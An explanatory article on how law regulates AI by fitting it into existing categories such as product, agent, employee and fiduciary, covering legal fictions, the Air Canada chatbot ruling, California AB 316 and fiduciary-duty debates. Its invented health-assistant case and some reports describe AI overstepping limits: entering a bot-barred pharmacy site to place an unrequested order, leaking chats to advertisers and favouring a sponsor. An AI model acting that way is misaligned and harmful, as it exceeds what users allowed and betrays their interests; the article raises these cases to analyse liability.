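# Regulating AI by treating it as an existing legal category

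## Legal fictions and what follows from a legal category

Courts and lawmakers often regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by treating an AI system, or the company behind it, as something existing law already covers, such as a product, an employee, an agent, a fiduciary (someone trusted to act for another person), or an organisation named in a particular statute. This is usually quicker than writing new law for AI alone, because each category comes with duties, defences and decided cases. But the choice of category can also settle questions that nobody considered when making it, such as who pays when everyone was careful, and some harms fall outside the category entirely.

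Much of the argument over legal categories for AI is about whether the developer or the deployer should be held responsible for a given harm. A developer builds an AI model or system. A deployer uses the system or offers it to others, and often buys the underlying model from a developer.

### Legal fictions

Some of these classifications are close to literally true, but others plainly are not. A chatbot does not have a job, for example. A legal fiction is a rule that attaches legal consequences to something by treating it as something everyone involved knows it is not. *The Ethics of Legal Fictions* (Stern, 2017) collects examples from several centuries. In ancient Rome, a foreigner could falsely plead that he was a citizen, and the defendant had no right to deny it, so that the court would have power over the case. English judges accepted the plea that Bordeaux was in London so that they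 could hear a dispute that belonged in France.

The corporation is the legal fiction people are most used to. Pope Innocent IV used the phrase *persona ficta*, or fictitious person, in church law (Luft 2024, *What's in a Name?*). In 1819 the US Supreme Court described a corporation as "an artificial person, existing in contemplation of law" (quoted in Boyte 2014, *The Conceits of Our Legal Imagination*). As a legal person, a corporation can make contracts and sue in its own name, even against its own members, and the law treats it as separate from its shareholders and directors. Courts also convict corporations of crimes that require intent, although a corporation has no mind with which to form it (Gervais and Nay 2026, *The Phantom Agent*).

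In admiralty law, the law of shipping, a sailor with unpaid wages can sue the ship itself. The ship is named as the defendant, court officers arrest it in harbour, and the court can sell it if nobody pays. This helps the sailor because the owner may be abroad or hard to identify, while the ship is at the dock. Governments rely on a similar idea when they seize property connected with a crime. Knauer, in *Legal fictions and juristic truth*, describes those proceedings as resting on the fiction that the object itself was bad.

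The standard account of when legal fictions are useful comes from Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher who published three articles on them in 1930 and 1931. Fuller defined a fiction as either a statement that its maker knows to be wholly or partly false, or "a false statement recognized as having utility". A fiction therefore differs from a lie, which is meant to deceive, and from a mistake, which the speaker believes. Fuller wrote that a fiction "becomes dangerous and loses its utility" once people believe it. Knauer takes this to mean that the danger shrinks as people acknowledge the falsehood more openly.

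Boyte notes that Fuller did not explain the danger at length, and supplies an example. In 1816 an English judge, Lord Eldon, had charge of the estate of a man who had lost his sanity. Eldon granted the man's niece an allowance on the assumption that her uncle would have given it himself, without asking whether the two had any relationship. Courts later applied this "substituted judgment" to medicine, using it to decide on sterilisation and the withdrawal of life support, even for people who had never been able to form a preference. A convenient guess about money had become a way of making decisions about someone's body, and courts had stopped asking what the person wanted.

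A fiction can also mislead by suggesting more than the rule behind it supports. Fuller's example was the old maxim that husband and wife are one person. Courts never treated them as one person in every respect, so a reader who reasoned from the maxim would get the law wrong. Someone who reasoned from "the chatbot is an employee" to a minimum wage for chatbots would make the same error.

Fuller doubted that a judge who could state a new rule plainly should ever prefer a fiction. Del Mar, in *Recovering legal fictions*, replies that Fuller evaluated fictions by looking at a single case. A court that uses a fiction commits itself to less than one that announces a rule, and later courts can turn the fiction into a rule or quietly drop it. This helps when judges face a technology they don't yet understand. Scholars still propose new fictions for this purpose, such as the one in Mukherjee and Chang's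 *Operational Agency* (2026) for tracing blame through AI systems that have no legal personality.

Fuller's reasoning implies that the most blatant fictions about AI should worry people least. Nobody believes an AI is literally an employee. But calling AI a product isn't obviously false, because companies make and sell software. Knauer would not count a legislature's decision to bring software within product law as a fiction at all. Because the label is nearly true, people can easily forget that somebody chose it for a purpose.

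### Three routes into a category

A court can reason by analogy. Landowners traditionally owed little to trespassers, but when a child wandered onto the land and was hurt at a swimming pool or by a machine, judges treated the owner as having invited the child in and held the owner liable. In *Binions v Evans* (1972), which Boyte describes, the buyers of a cottage paid less for it because a 79-year-old widow had been promised she could live there for life. They then told her to leave. The English judge Lord Denning held that they were trustees for her benefit, though nobody had set up a trust.

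Courts apply analogies one dispute at a time, after the event. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* regards this as the method's strength. It argues that nobody can foresee every complication of a general-purpose technology, so extending existing agency law step by step will work better than any framework that one person or a small group designs in advance. The drawbacks are that someone must first get hurt and be able to afford a lawsuit, and that courts in different places may choose different analogies.

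A legislature can instead enact a deeming provision, a clause that declares a thing to belong to a category. The US Copyright Act has one that makes the employer the "author" of what an employee writes on the job. Luft distinguishes such clauses from presumptions. Evidence can overturn a presumption, such as a criminal defendant's innocence, but not a deeming provision. If a statute declares that chatbots are products, a company can't change that classification by proving in court that its chatbot is really a service.

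It is harder to say how far a legal fiction extends, but the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Fowler v Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2020) helps answer that question. Martin Fowler lived in South Africa and worked as a diver in British waters, and the court assumed that he was an employee. A British tax statute treats employed seabed divers as self-employed, because they commonly paid their own costs and lawmakers wanted them to have the more generous rules on expenses. A tax treaty between Britain and South Africa lets Britain tax wages that people earn there, but leaves the profits of the self-employed to their home country. Fowler argued that the fiction carried over into the treaty, so Britain could not tax him. The Court of Appeal agreed by a majority, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed its decision.

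Lord Briggs, who gave the judgment, drew the guidance from earlier cases. A court should ask for what purpose, and between which people, the legislature created the fiction, and apply it only that far. It should avoid absurd or unjust results unless clear language requires them. It should still accept whatever would inevitably follow if the fiction were true, and Lord Asquith had earlier warned against letting the imagination "boggle" at such consequences. These instructions are in tension, as Lord Briggs partly acknowledged. The court decided the divers' case on the fiction's purpose. *Deeming provision in UK tax act did not apply to tax treaty*, by Pinsent Masons, quotes the reasoning that Parliament meant to adjust how Britain taxed these divers, not to exempt them. Only British courts must follow the judgment, but its lesson for drafting is general. A law that deems AI a product so that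 injured people can sue may not make it a product for any other purpose, so a legislature that wants a wider effect should state it in the law.

A company can also take on a role itself, by contract or by conduct. It might promise in its terms of service to act only in the user's interest, or it might behave in a way that leads people to rely on it. The outward impression is usually what counts. Gervais and Nay cite *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a Virginia court held a man to the sale of his farm, although he insisted he had signed as a joke, because his words and behaviour had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Duties that a company accepts voluntarily need no new law and no strained comparison, but the company that writes the promise can usually also write a disclaimer.

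### How an analogy steers policy

Judges and legislators can choose from many comparisons for AI. In *AI is Like…*, a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 of them and sorted them into five themes.

| Theme | What it describes | Examples | What the examples bring to the fore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | Black box; software; product | Opacity; bugs; product safety rules |
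| Operation | How it works | Agent; optimisation process | Conflicts between an agent's goals and its principal's; systems that pursue the wrong target |
| Relation | How people relate to it as a possible subject | Tool; animal; legal entity | Reliability; who answers for its acts; limited legal personhood |
| Function | What people use it for | Advisor; weapon; substitute for labour | Confidentiality and loyalty; the laws of war; retraining |
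| Impact | Its side effects | Pollutant of society; usurper of human decisions | Unreliable information; loss of autonomy |

Maas argues that a metaphor can steer policy at five points. It can affect which inventions people pursue. For example, describing electric cars as a "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers and investors interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1. It can draw particular academic fields to study a technology. It can determine whether an issue reaches the regulatory agenda, and campaigners who stressed gruesome injuries had more success against blinding lasers than against "killer robots". Once an issue is on the agenda, the metaphor favours some remedies over others. Finally, it shapes how legislators draft laws and how judges rule. In the copyright suits against the makers of AI image generators, plaintiffs called the systems collage tools that store compressed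 copies of artists' work, which suggests infringement, while others compared them to an art inspector who takes measurements, which suggests study.

Most of this evidence comes from case histories, which make it hard to tell whether the metaphor influenced the policy or merely accompanied it. A 2011 experiment that Maas cites suggests a real but limited effect. People who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend policing and punishment, while people who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on public-health measures, though a majority of the virus group still preferred law and order.

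Maas's criticism of the word "product" doesn't depend on psychology. Product safety rules deal with things that reach consumers, so they can miss risks that arise while a company is still developing a system. They also handle injuries better than violations of fundamental rights, which do not always look like consumer harms. Maas also warns that any such term written into a statute is a stand-in for what lawmakers care about, and may no longer match it as technology changes. In the 1990s, US export controls used fixed thresholds for "high-performance computers", which ordinary progress in computing made outdated. The Outer Space Treaty bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union later developed a system that could send them through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit. For each of the 55 analogies, Maas suggests asking which features of AI it leaves out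 and which institutions it puts in charge. He thinks people cannot stop using analogies, and he does not conclude that any one of the 55 is correct.

### What a category brings with it

The most important consequence of a legal category is its liability rule, which determines when someone must pay for harm. Under negligence, the injured person must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the harm. Judges and juries compare the defendant's conduct with the ordinary care of an imaginary "reasonable person", who is also a legal fiction. Under strict liability, the injured person need not prove that anyone was careless, though in product cases they generally still have to show that the product had a defect. Gervais and Nay report that American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, so plaintiffs had to prove negligence and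 tie it to a specific human error.

Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong, usually an employer for what an employee did at work. The employer can be blameless, but the employee must have committed a wrong. This makes the doctrine hard to apply to software, which has no legal duties to breach. The Institute for Law & AI describes a choice between pretending that AI agents have duties and actually giving them some.

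Three of the categories classify the AI system. If the law treats it as a product, like a car or a medicine, its maker is liable for defects, often without proof of carelessness. If the law treats it as an employee, the business that deploys it is liable for its wrongs as it would be for those of its staff. If the law treats it as an agent in the legal sense, it acts on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control. The principal is then bound by what the agent does within its authority, and may have to pay for harm the agent causes.

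The remaining two categories, fiduciary and covered entity, classify the company. A fiduciary holds a position of trust, as a doctor or lawyer does, and owes the client loyalty, care and confidentiality. An AI company in that position could not put its own profit ahead of its users' interests. A covered entity is an organisation that a particular statute applies to, as US health privacy law applies to hospitals and insurers. An AI company covered by such a statute must meet its requirements whether or not the company has harmed anyone.

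Agency belongs in both groups, since some lawyers argue that the company, rather than its software, is the user's agent. The word "agent" adds to the confusion because engineers use "AI agent" for software that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as browsing, buying or running code, whether or not the law treats it as anyone's agent. Maas's atlas covers comparisons for the technology, so it includes "product" and "agent" but not "covered entity". It mentions the fiduciary category only under "advisor", as a possible way to keep AI advisors loyal to the people they advise.

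The categories differ on so many points at once that comparing them takes a fixed set of questions:

1. Who owes the duty? It may be the developer, the deployer, the user who set the system going, or several of them together.
2. To whom do they owe it? A duty to customers does nothing for a bystander.
3. To what standard? Reasonable care, freedom from defects and undivided loyalty are very different demands.
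4. Does the duty apply before harm or after it? Compensation comes after, though the prospect of paying it may change behaviour earlier. Duties to test a system or report on it apply even if nothing goes wrong.
5. Who enforces it? If only a regulator can act, an injured person depends on that regulator's staff and priorities. If only the injured can act, small harms to many people may go unanswered.

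An invented case shows where the answers diverge. A company offers a health assistant to 1 million users. The company is the deployer, and the assistant runs on a model from another firm, the developer. The assistant does four things wrong:

- (a) It recommends a sponsor's supplement that is worse and dearer than the alternative.
- (b) It passes users' chats to an advertiser.
- (c) It wrongly tells 1 user in 100,000 to stop taking a medicine that the user needs, and each resulting injury costs $400,000.
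- (d) It enters the website of a pharmacy that bars bots, and places a $900 order that nobody asked for.

The four wrongs have different victims. The supplement and the chats affect users who suffer no physical injury and may not know that anything happened. The medicine error seriously injures a few users. The order harms a user, who faces a $900 charge, and the pharmacy, which had no dealings with the company and whose rules the assistant broke.

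Only the medicine error has enough figures to calculate the losses. If it injures one in 100,000 of 1 million users, 10 people are hurt, and at $400,000 each their losses total $4 million, or $4 per user. American judges sometimes test reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that a safeguard would prevent all 10 errors. If it costs $3 million, a company that leaves it out is negligent and owes the $4 million. If it costs $6 million, leaving it out is reasonable by this test, and the 10 patients bear their own losses. Under the purest form of strict liability, which requires no proof of a defect, the company pays the $4 million in either case. It would still not buy the $6 million safeguard, because paying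 the patients costs less, so at that price strict liability changes who bears the loss but not the number of injuries.

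## From 1999: software as its owner's instrument

A contract needs two parties who agree, but by the late 1990s many companies were letting computers place and accept orders with no person watching. A car maker's computer might detect that a part was running low and order more from the supplier's computer, which would confirm the order and start the shipment. If the supplier then regretted the price, it could argue that no contract existed because no person had meant to make one. American lawmakers responded by treating the computer as a tool of whoever used it, so its orders count as that person's orders. Courts have since reasoned in much the same way about chatbots that give false information.

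### Contracts that nobody read

The American version of the rule comes from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated tool that can start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing what it does. Under section 14, two electronic agents can make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. According to the official comments, the necessary human intention comes from programming the machine and putting it to use. That initial decision covers the orders that follow.

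Section 9 determines whose order it is. According to the comments, a purchase order belongs to a person if, for example, they type their own name on it, an employee with permission types it for them, or their computer issues it automatically when stock runs low.

The drafters described an electronic agent as a machine and a tool, not as an agent in the legal sense. They reasoned that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own.

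They also made some allowance for mistakes, mainly by people. Suppose a shopper wants 100 widgets but types 1,000, and the seller's website gives no chance to correct the number. Under section 10, the shopper can cancel by telling the seller promptly, returning the goods and taking no benefit from them. The seller can't remove this right in its terms, but it can avoid this by adding a confirmation screen. Companies therefore had a reason to add one long before anyone sold AI shopping assistants. Section 10 offers much less when the machine makes the error, and the ordinary law of mistake applies unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching errors.

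The drafters thought programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", by learning from experience and rewriting their own instructions. They left courts to interpret the definition accordingly if that happened.

### Why a program is not a legal agent

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of American agency law, takes the same view of software. According to DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, it does so because an agent must agree to act for a principal and must be a "person", meaning a human being or an organisation that can hold rights and owe duties. A computer program is neither, so agency law treats it as an instrument of the person using it, like a typewriter or a fax machine.

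This changes who pays when something goes wrong. A principal can often escape a contract by showing that an agent had no authority to make it. DeMott describes a man who ordered old railcars from an email address at a company called Recovery Express, where he held no formal position. His cheque for $115,757.36 bounced, and the seller sued the company and lost, because an email address alone did not give the seller good reason to think he could buy railcars for the company. If the company's own ordering software had sent the message, this defence would have been much harder to raise, since nobody gives authority to a tool.

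Employers can similarly avoid liability when an employee causes harm while on a "frolic", the legal term for a private errand unconnected with the job. DeMott rejects the comparison for software, arguing that when a program malfunctions in ways that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the user is in the same position as someone whose fax machine broke.

Lawyers had considered other solutions. *Bridging the Accountability Gap* (2010) describes a 1996 article by Tom Allen and Robin Widdison, which the drafters of the uniform act quoted, comparing four of them:

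- Courts could relax the need for intention, and accept a trader's general willingness to honour whatever the computer agrees.
- They could treat the computer as a tool for communicating.
- They could refuse to enforce contracts that autonomous programs make. The other side often can't tell what kind of program it is dealing with, so Allen and Widdison thought this would stifle trade.
- Legislators could make the program a legal person, with a public register that shows which company stands behind it and the limits of its liability.

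The uniform act combines the first two. Allen and Widdison called the tool approach a legal fiction when applied to programs that work out deals for themselves. They warned that it could hold people to unexpected and unreasonable contracts, whereas under agency law a court could ask what the program had permission to do.

The German scholars Steffen Wettig and Zehendner, writing in 2003 and 2004, tested three existing categories and had trouble finding a better fit. A representative must be a legal person, and a program that exceeded its mandate would have no money to pay for it. A messenger only carries someone else's words, but these programs influence the terms. Minors make small purchases for themselves, but a program buys for somebody else. Wettig and Zehendner proposed a new "electronic person", which would have required legislation.

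### Air Canada's chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a bereavement fare, a reduced price for people travelling because of a death. The website's chatbot said that passengers could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the airline's bereavement page, which the chatbot had linked to, ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, although it admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", as Business Law Today reports.

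Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes online. Air Canada argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website and that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". That wording was the tribunal's summary of an argument the airline had barely explained, although many accounts credit Air Canada with the idea of a separate entity. The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website, in a passage that Low (2024) singled out for other private-law scholars. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

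Even with the chatbot's words treated as the airline's, Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation. Lerners lists five requirements: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, the statement was untrue or misleading, the airline made it negligently, Moffatt relied on it, and Moffatt lost money as a result. In February 2024, the tribunal found that all five were met and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

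The decision does not bind other courts. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as a small extension of older cases about pre-programmed tools. Because the claim depended on carelessness, a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence that Air Canada did not establish.

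### California bars the "AI did it" defence

California has since barred by statute the kind of argument that the tribunal thought Air Canada was making. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule applies to more than AI agents, because the definition of AI in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025) covers machine-based systems that vary in their level of autonomy.

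Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted". According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the section preserves every other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. A defendant can still present evidence that something else caused the injury, that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, or that another person or company was partly to blame. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

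The law therefore does not make anyone strictly liable. The company behind the health assistant could still defend against a negligence claim over the medicine error by showing that the only safeguard would have cost more than the harm it prevented, but not by saying that the assistant chose its own words.

The foreseeability defence may cause the most difficulty. A company whose AI agent does something bizarre is barred from blaming the agent's independence, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have predicted the behaviour. The more independently a system acts, the easier that argument is to make. Courts will have to decide how far companies can use it to get around the bar. Evidence of earlier incidents should weaken the argument, because a company that knows its agents sometimes ignore instructions can hardly call the next case unforeseeable.

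### Google's own words

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Some of them falsely linked two German publishing companies to scams, and the publishers went to court in Munich. On 28 May 2026, the regional court held Google directly liable. Vetrugno (2026) points out in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* that the theory of liability was unusual, though the falsehood was ordinary.

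German law had long protected Google from direct responsibility for pages that its search engine finds, because other people write them. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the court's reasons for refusing to extend that protection to AI Overviews. The summaries use their own wording, and they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. Treating them like search results would also leave people harmed by invented claims without a remedy, since there might be no human author to sue.

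The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the answers for themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The judges also denied the summaries free-speech protection because an algorithm had produced them, Security Management (2026) reports. That denial fits awkwardly with the court's finding on liability, which treated the summaries as Google's own statements. A speaker normally has free-speech protection.

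The court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that awards no damages. It bars Google from repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Google announced that it would appeal. The publishers still had an easier case than Moffatt in one respect, because German courts can generally order someone to stop making an unlawful false statement without finding that they were careless.

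### The owner's duty

Under the instrument rule, whoever uses software is responsible for its output as if it were their own act. For a company with a chatbot, this means taking as much care over the chatbot's answers as over its printed terms, by checking them against company policy, correcting errors that customers report, and asking for confirmation before any payment. Anyone who could complain about an act by the company can complain about the same act by its chatbot. But the rule requires no testing, record-keeping or reporting in advance, and it usually has force only after somebody is harmed and sues.

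Treating software as its owner's instrument also does little to settle the developer's responsibility. Moffatt did not need to find out who had built the chatbot, which made the claim simpler, but the tribunal's reasoning put no pressure on the developer. If one model gives the same wrong answer through 500 companies' chatbots, each company is responsible to its own customers, but the developer may be the only one able to fix the fault. AB 316 prevents developers from blaming the model's autonomy, but an injured person still needs a separate legal ground for suing them. The Munich court did not have to address this issue because Google both built the system and offered it to the public.

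Another gap is that the rule gives no reason to stop software from doing anything its owner could lawfully do. A shop assistant who recommends a more expensive brand without lying about it usually commits no legal wrong, so a chatbot that steers users towards a sponsor's supplement may escape liability too. Scale can also matter, because one person who sends a public office a long, pointless letter breaks no law, but a system that sends 100,000 of them could stop the office from working.

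Wrongs that depend on knowledge are harder still. Fraud generally requires that someone knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Agency law can treat a principal as knowing what its agent knows, but the law attributes no knowledge to a tool. If a chatbot misleads customers and nobody at the company realises, the customers may have a negligence claim but not a fraud claim.

### The $900 order

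The health assistant described earlier also entered the website of a pharmacy that bars bots and placed a $900 order nobody had asked for. Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), which treats AI agents as tools that cannot consent to anything, cites a journalist's account of an OpenAI agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs.

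If the assistant used the user's name and payment card, the pharmacy can argue that the assistant was the user's tool, so the order was the user's. Under section 14, it is no defense that the user never saw the order. The right to cancel in section 10 doesn't help either, because it covers a person who makes an error while dealing with the other side's machine, and here the user's own machine made the error. The user could still turn to the law of mistake. American courts sometimes release a party who alone was mistaken, chiefly when the other side had reason to know of the mistake or when enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. An order for 1,000 pizzas might alert the seller to a mistake, but an order for $900 of medicine probably would not.

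The pharmacy's ban on bots complicates this. The uniform act applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, and the pharmacy could say that it agreed to deal only with people using its website. That argument may help a pharmacy that wants to cancel, but it does less for a user who wants a refund from a pharmacy that is content to keep the money. The pharmacy could also complain about the intrusion and treat it as the act of the company that runs the assistant. Amazon has litigated that question against the AI company Perplexity over Perplexity's shopping agent.

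The user could try to recover the $900 from the company by arguing that the company was also using the tool. The instrument rule doesn't settle who the user is when one person runs the software and another gives it instructions. The company will probably try to settle this in its terms of service, and Desai and Riedl expect such terms to disclaim any promise that the software will work perfectly. If a human assistant had placed the order without permission, the user would normally owe the pharmacy nothing, unless the user had given the pharmacy reason to think the assistant could buy on their behalf.

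## From 2014: companies as fiduciaries of their users

Under the instrument rule, a company can usually let its chatbot favour a sponsor, just as a shop can let its staff do so. But doctors are fiduciaries and must put their patients first, so a doctor who recommends a drug because its maker pays a commission can commit a legal wrong, even if the drug works. In 2014, American legal scholars began arguing that internet companies should owe similar duties to their users. Neither Congress nor the courts adopted the idea for social media, but scholars have revived it now that people ask chatbots for medical and financial advice.

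### Loyalty, care and confidentiality

A fiduciary makes decisions that matter to another person, the beneficiary, who usually can't tell whether those decisions are good. For example, few patients can judge whether they need an operation, and few savers can judge a pension fund.

A financial adviser owes clients duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality. The duty of care requires competent work, so an adviser who recommends a fund without looking into its risks breaks it. The duty of loyalty concerns the reasons for the advice. An adviser breaks it by putting a client's $100,000 in a fund because the fund pays the adviser a $2,000 commission, unless the client knew about the commission and agreed to it. The duty of confidentiality forbids the adviser to pass on or exploit what the client reveals, such as an illness or a coming divorce.

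The duty of care resembles ordinary negligence law, but the duty of loyalty has no close equivalent there. A court can make the adviser hand over the $2,000 even if the fund does well and the client loses nothing. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) gives the example of a trustee who puts trust money into a venture from which the trustee profits. The trustee is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because the wrong lies in deciding under a conflict of interest. Fiduciaries must remove such a conflict if they can. If they can't, they must keep it from influencing their decisions, and if that is impossible too, they must give up the activity.

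Some people become fiduciaries by taking a recognised position, such as trustee. Courts can also find that a relationship has become fiduciary because one person undertook to act for another, who reasonably relied on that undertaking. Power alone is not enough, since employers have a great deal of power over their employees without being their fiduciaries.

### The information fiduciary

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed extending these duties to internet companies in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (Balkin, 2014). He pointed out that doctors, lawyers and accountants may not reveal what they learn about their clients or use it against them. An online company may learn just as much but has no such duties to its users. It can do whatever its terms of service allow, and it often reserves the right to change the terms. If the law treated the company as an "information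 fiduciary", it could not use personal data against its users even if it had never promised not to.

The idea appealed partly for constitutional reasons. Companies can invoke the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, against laws that restrict what they do with data. But it generally doesn't give lawyers a right to publish their clients' secrets. Balkin argued that the same reasoning would protect privacy rules from First Amendment challenges when the rules apply to companies in a similar position of trust. The category might also limit what the police can obtain. Under *Smith v. Maryland*, a 1979 Supreme Court decision, people generally lose constitutional protection for information they hand to a third party. Balkin suggested that courts could require a warrant when the third party is an information fiduciary.

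Balkin thought a company's duties should depend on its service and on how much trust and dependence it encouraged, so Facebook would not owe its users everything that a paediatrician owes a patient. Legislators might struggle to define these duties, so Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, suggested letting companies volunteer to be fiduciaries in return for benefits such as tax breaks or legal immunity. Balkin and Zittrain later made the case together in *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy*. They worried about advice as well as data, and warned that a company's ideology or paying partners could quietly distort what it told people.

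### Khan and Pozen's objections

By 2019 the idea had wide support. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, appeared to endorse it, according to the Open Markets Institute's *“Information Fiduciaries” Idea Won't Fix Platform Monopolies*. The main critique came that year in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, by David Pozen of Columbia Law School and Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Khan and Pozen (2019) agreed that the platforms were doing harm but doubted that treating them as fiduciaries could fix it.

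Khan and Pozen's most influential objection concerned shareholders. Facebook's directors already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders, and a change that helps users will often cost those shareholders money, because the company's paying customers are advertisers who want access to people it has profiled. The two argued that Facebook could not put users first without dismantling its targeted advertising business, a step Balkin had ruled out.

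Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) replied that this misdescribes corporate law. Tuch's summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance explains that Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, requires directors to use their discretion within the law. A director can't defend illegal pollution as profitable. If a statute required loyalty to users, directors would have to obey it, and shareholders could not complain about the lost revenue. Many asset managers already belong to companies with shareholders of their own and still owe fiduciary duties to the investors whose money they manage.

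Tuch's answer deals with the legal conflict better than the commercial one. A platform's managers would still profit from every unnoticed breach, and would face that temptation in almost every product decision. Serwin, Richards and colleagues argue in *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* that companies' and users' interests overlap more than the debate assumed. If a company can't operate without personal data, its directors' existing duties may require them to make sure it obtains and uses the data lawfully and sustainably. But directors owe those duties to the company, so a user could not sue for a breach.

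Khan and Pozen also thought the comparison with doctors was weak. A doctor needs sensitive information to treat a patient and exercises expert judgement in doing so. Facebook could provide access to its communications network without tracking people across the internet. Patients also broadly understand what they are agreeing to, whereas surveys suggested that over two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know that it sorted them by interests and traits. Khan and Pozen feared that treating platforms as fiduciaries would distract legislators from the platforms' market power, and they considered the benefit under the First Amendment illusory.

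Balkin (2020), in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, insisted that the proposal was "fully consistent" with managers' duties to shareholders, though it would change how companies made money. The duties would "run with the data", also binding anyone who received it. Balkin wanted privacy and competition reform together, and warned that competition policy alone might make privacy worse. US law gives platforms broad immunity for what their users post, and Balkin proposed that in exchange they should accept fiduciary duties, let other applications connect to theirs, and open their algorithms to government inspectors.

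Other scholars thought that Khan and Pozen had misunderstood the purpose of the comparison. Daniel Solove objected on the blog TeachPrivacy that they took it "far too literally", since legislators could adapt ideas from fiduciary law without applying all of it. But adapting the law gives up some of what made the category attractive, because courts can apply existing law immediately, while a legislature would first have to write the adapted duties.

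### The Data Care Act and India's "data fiduciary"

In December 2018, Senator Brian Schatz and more than a dozen other Democrats introduced the Data Care Act, which would have placed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online service providers. Schatz reintroduced it in later sessions, but Congress has never passed it. *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties*, an LPE Project contribution to the debate over Khan and Pozen's article, noted that no court had yet recognised an information fiduciary. Three years later, according to *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), American privacy law still contained no duty of loyalty.

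India adopted the word in its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which calls any organisation that decides why and how to process personal data a "data fiduciary". A government committee led by a retired judge, B. N. Srikrishna, had recommended the term in 2018 to express a relationship of trust. But the definition closely matches what European law calls a "controller", and the duties are mostly those of ordinary data protection law. A data fiduciary must generally explain what it is doing, obtain consent unless the act permits the use without it, keep the data secure, and report breaches. The act adds duties for "significant" data fiduciaries, which the government designates, and for data about children. The contents of Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D's *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reflect these additional duties.

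India's act calls companies fiduciaries but omits a fiduciary's central duty, which is loyalty. Nothing in the act requires a company to avoid conflicts of interest or to put adult users first. A company with valid consent may use a person's data to sell that person an inferior product. The closest the act comes to a duty of loyalty is its protection for children, which restricts tracking and targeted advertising.

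### Robo-advisers

Fiduciary duties already apply to robo-advisers, online services that ask customers about their age, finances and appetite for risk, then use an algorithm to choose and manage their investments. The US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers firms that advise others about securities for compensation, and in 1963 the Supreme Court read it as reflecting the fiduciary nature of that work. The act defines advisers by the service they provide, so a firm that replaces its human advisers with software is still an adviser. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the act, confirmed in 2017 that robo-advisers owe these duties.

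The leading enforcement case concerns Charles Schwab, a large American broker. Schwab charged no advisory fee for its robo-adviser but required clients to hold preset amounts of cash, as Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Brings Robo-Adviser Case Against Charles Schwab* (2022) explains. Between March 2015 and November 2018, the cash made up 6% to 29.4% of clients' assets, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

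Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash. Its own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would make clients less money without reducing their risk. The SEC announced in *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) that three Schwab subsidiaries would pay $187 million, made up of about $52 million in profit from the practice, with interest, and a $135 million penalty. The subsidiaries neither admitted nor denied the findings, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review their policies.

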